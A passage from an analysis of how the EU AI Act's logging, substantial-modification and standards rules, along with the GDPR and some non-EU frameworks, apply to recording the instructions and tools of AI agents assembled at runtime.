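A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one (Annex I of the Act), or because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses (Annex III), which includes uses in employment, education and credit. Nannini and colleagues class an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, but an ordinary customer-service agent only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions.

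Moreau's assistant books holidays and looks up pay, so it probably falls outside the list. That would change if managers used it to decide whom to promote. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, treats assessing employees for promotion as a high-risk use.

A system's intended purpose depends largely on how its provider describes it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions, if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. The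 guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Runtime assembly makes such exclusions harder to prove. The same application might build an agent to book meeting rooms in response to one message and another to compare job applicants in response to the next. If the company says it excludes recruitment, its best evidence is a record of the instructions and tools its agents had.

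### When the duties begin

The logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the Act do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, but a week before that date the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the sections containing those articles. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk under Annex I.

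Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. For an agent assembled at runtime, combining existing tools in a new way is presumably not a design change, but replacing a rule based on users' roles with a model that picks the tools probably is. A company relying on the exemption will need dated versions of its assembly rule to show which kind of change it made.

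The Omnibus also adds fines for breaches of Article 25(4). This article requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A company could use this requirement to obtain logs that its cloud provider holds. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, gains the power to order operators under its direct supervision to retain data and documents. Such an order can preserve a log or tool list only if it was saved in the first place.

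### Whether Article 12 covers the configuration

A company could reasonably argue that it doesn't have to log system prompts, because Article 12 requires logs of events and a system prompt is not an event. It could also argue that legislators listed particular fields where they wanted them, which they did only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

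A company could also argue that configuration belongs in the technical documentation, which Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires separately and which must describe relevant changes over the system's life. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this requirement into questions about how providers distinguish relevant changes from minor ones and what they record about each, such as the date, the person responsible and the justification.

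Dividing the evidence between documentation and logs works for a stored agent. For an agent assembled at runtime, the documentation can describe only the assembly rule and the catalogue of parts. If the log does not show what the rule produced, it can hardly serve the purposes in Article 12, such as identifying situations in which an agent had a dangerous tool. The biometric rules give this reading some support, because they require a record of the reference database, which is a knowledge source that the system's results depend on.

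Article 12 is probably best read as requiring logs to record enough of the configuration to identify the agent that ran, but not a complete record of each invocation. For a stored agent that callers cannot override, a version number may be enough. For an agent assembled at runtime, the log would usually need at least the tool list and the instructions, or references to stored copies of them. No court has ruled on this because the duty has not yet taken effect.

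Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts untraceably. Drift is a gradual change in behaviour, for example as an agent accumulates memories. It is harder to trace than runtime assembly, where the harness selects every part and can record what it selected. But a company that discards that record is in much the same position as one whose agents drift untraceably.

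### When a runtime configuration is a substantial modification

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements before it reaches the market. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a substantial modification under the Act is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system legally counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. Under Article 25, a customer who makes such a change takes on the duties of a provider.

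The table of changes in *Update Opacity* (2026) treats any change to the assessed purpose as substantial, and considers whether the provider foresaw the change only for other kinds of change. Applying the foresight test to changes of purpose as well would rarely alter the result, because a provider would normally have assessed any purpose it had planned for.

A strict reading of "substantial modification" could make runtime assembly unlawful in practice. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes to identify a system by a "configuration digest" and to count any change in the digest as a substantial modification. If the company with 98,304 possible configurations had assessed one of them, each of the other 98,303 would need its own assessment. If the digest were an ordinary hash, correcting a typing error would also require a new assessment. The Act counts a change as substantial only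 if it was unforeseen and affects compliance or purpose, and the proposal drops both conditions.

A digest is more useful for detecting every change, so that a person or a program can then apply the legal test. The company could also compute it over the assembly rule, the catalogue and the limits, which change far less often than the agents built from them.

That approach fits the wording of the Act, which makes the initial assessment the reference point. Schnurr observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the assessment's scope. A provider could submit its rule, its catalogue and its list of forbidden combinations. Every configuration within those bounds would then be foreseen, and there would be a question of substantial modification only when someone changed the bounds or an agent fell outside them.

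Schnurr tests the concept on a retailer that buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The last column of the table below adds the nearest equivalent in an agent.

| Change | Schnurr's view | Equivalent in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer also assesses its own staff for promotion, using new data and video analysis | Probably substantial | New tools and knowledge sources for a new purpose |
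| It extends the system to all its job openings | Unclear | A wider group of people affected |
| It retrains the system on recent applications of the same kind | Unclear | A refreshed document index |
| It changes the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear; the risk may shift although the code and training data stay the same | New instructions or guardrail thresholds |
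| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Depends on what the initial assessment anticipated | A new model |

The change to the vendor's settings most resembles runtime assembly. A vendor that supplies a settings page must have foreseen that customers would use it, but may not have foreseen every value they could enter. Similarly, a provider that lists 20 parts has in a sense foreseen all 98,304 combinations, but may have tested only a few. A broad scope therefore spares the provider reassessments, but it must show that everything in the scope meets the requirements, which is difficult when parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

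Schnurr also describes a hospital that links four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates patients' surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to set its threshold for raising an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system may now receive inputs outside the range its vendor tested, and its performance may decline although nobody has changed it. An agent that depends on another company's tool server or on sub-agents can likewise become less safe even when each supplier makes only approved changes.

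General-purpose systems often have no initial assessment to compare with. The test under Article 25 is then whether someone changed the system's purpose so that it became high-risk. Schnurr considers this a poor fit for agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from anyone's decision to deploy them. In AWS Labs' framework, for example, a model could respond to a manager's question by assembling an agent that compares job applicants, even if nobody at the company had decided to offer such a tool.

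Moreau's case would not involve a substantial modification even if the assistant were high-risk, because the company had planned the manager's configuration and a fault gave it to the wrong person. The incident would still belong in the log as a situation that may present a risk.

Further guidance may settle some of this. According to Schnurr, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines in June 2026 on substantial modification and on responsibilities between companies.

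### What the draft standards add

Companies can comply with the Act's generally worded requirements by applying harmonised standards. A system that meets a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on October 21, 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standards on logging were still in development.

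ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging technology, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard that ties logging to Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on June 5 that the first had reached its final draft and the second was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. DIN, the German standards body, now lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. Catalogue entries give planned publication dates of May 30, 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and June 14, 2027 for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. If both are published on schedule, companies will have about six months with the finished texts before the duties begin.

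The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives the strongest support for logging the configuration. A note describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning from its automatic logs, in enough detail for an authority to verify that it conformed to "the version placed on the market" and stayed within its intended purpose. For an agent assembled at runtime, that version can only be the rule for assembling it and that rule's limits. The authority would have to compare the agent's tools and instructions with what the rule allowed, so the logs would need to contain or identify them. However, the note is attached to a definition in a draft, so it is not a requirement and may change.

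The draft defines an event as a change of state of any type, including an expected change that does not occur. A new tool in an agent's list and the refresh that failed on the night of April 1 both fit this definition. The draft's own examples are more traditional: sensor readings, accuracy, security status and data quality. A separate clause covers events that indicate a potential substantial modification. The draft extends log retention beyond six months where necessary. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

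The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 allows, but does not require, logs to include a "status snapshot", which records conditions at one moment, such as the state of the model or the active components. This comes close to covering configuration. The draft's headings for events that trigger a log entry include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and model drift, but not changes to instructions or tools.

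Under this draft, providers select which events to log according to risk, and they must explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. A provider that left out the configuration would at least have to defend its criteria to an assessor. Selecting by risk is difficult because, as the draft's introduction acknowledges, developers often cannot know what is important to log until the system is running. They can correct the choice later for most events, but if each configuration lasts only one request, any that were not logged before the correction are lost.

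AESIA's guide is more practical, but it is not binding, and AESIA intends to revise it in light of the Omnibus. It recommends working out which records are needed before designing them, then controlling access, setting retention periods and deleting records securely. It lists the usual contents of a record, including a unique identifier, the user or system that logged the event, a description, the format, and the context and purpose in which the record arose. An agent's configuration would fit under context, but a company that followed the list without thinking about agents could easily leave it out.

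### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to any company in the EU that processes personal data, whether or not its agents are high-risk. A company may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. People can also ask a company to erase data about them. The duties Nannini and colleagues list for a customer-service agent that logs its conversations include minimising the personal data in those logs.

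These rules hardly restrict the parts of an invocation record that contain no personal data, such as the manager template and the tool definitions. The company needs a reason to store Hartog's name and salary, or Moreau's role and question, and it must set a date by which it will delete them.

The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company must process under a legal obligation or needs for legal claims. The legal-obligation exception covers only what the law requires. Articles 12, 19 and 26 will not require companies to keep agents' logs until December 2027, and then only for high-risk agents. Article 12 also does not list the fields to log, which lets a company log very little but makes it harder to justify logging a great deal. A company that logs a great deal should write down why it needs each field that contains personal data.

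The GDPR also requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply with it and to document every personal data breach, including the facts and effects. The disclosure of Hartog's salary was probably such a breach, so Moreau's employer would have had to establish what happened even though its assistant was probably not high-risk. Without the invocation record, it could have documented little more than Hartog's complaint.

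On February 18, 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued 71-page guidance on agents, which Nannini and colleagues summarise. The guidance confirms that a company remains responsible for what its agents do with personal data, however autonomous they are. It recommends keeping agents' memories separate for different users and purposes, limiting how long they last, and designing them so that the company can erase them. If a memory entered the model's input before it was erased, the invocation record may still contain a copy, so an erasure request has to cover the record too.

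The AEPD also adopts a "rule of 2" from security engineering. Without human oversight, an agent should not do all three of these things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and act autonomously in ways that affect people. A reviewer can check a stored agent's configuration against this rule once. But if the tools change between messages, an agent might read payroll data in one message and gain web access and an email tool in the next. To prove that it followed the rule, the company would need the tool list for every model call and evidence of any human oversight.

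### Outside the EU

Singapore's government published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and to define when a person must approve an action. These are limits on what any configuration may contain.

In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission governs how securities brokers and dealers preserve electronic records, though it was not written for agents. Since amendments in 2022, a firm can either store these records in a form that nobody can overwrite or keep a time-stamped audit trail from which it can recreate the original after any change or deletion. If an agent writes a client message that the firm has to preserve, the rule covers the message but does not expressly require the firm to keep the instructions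 and tools the agent used to write it.
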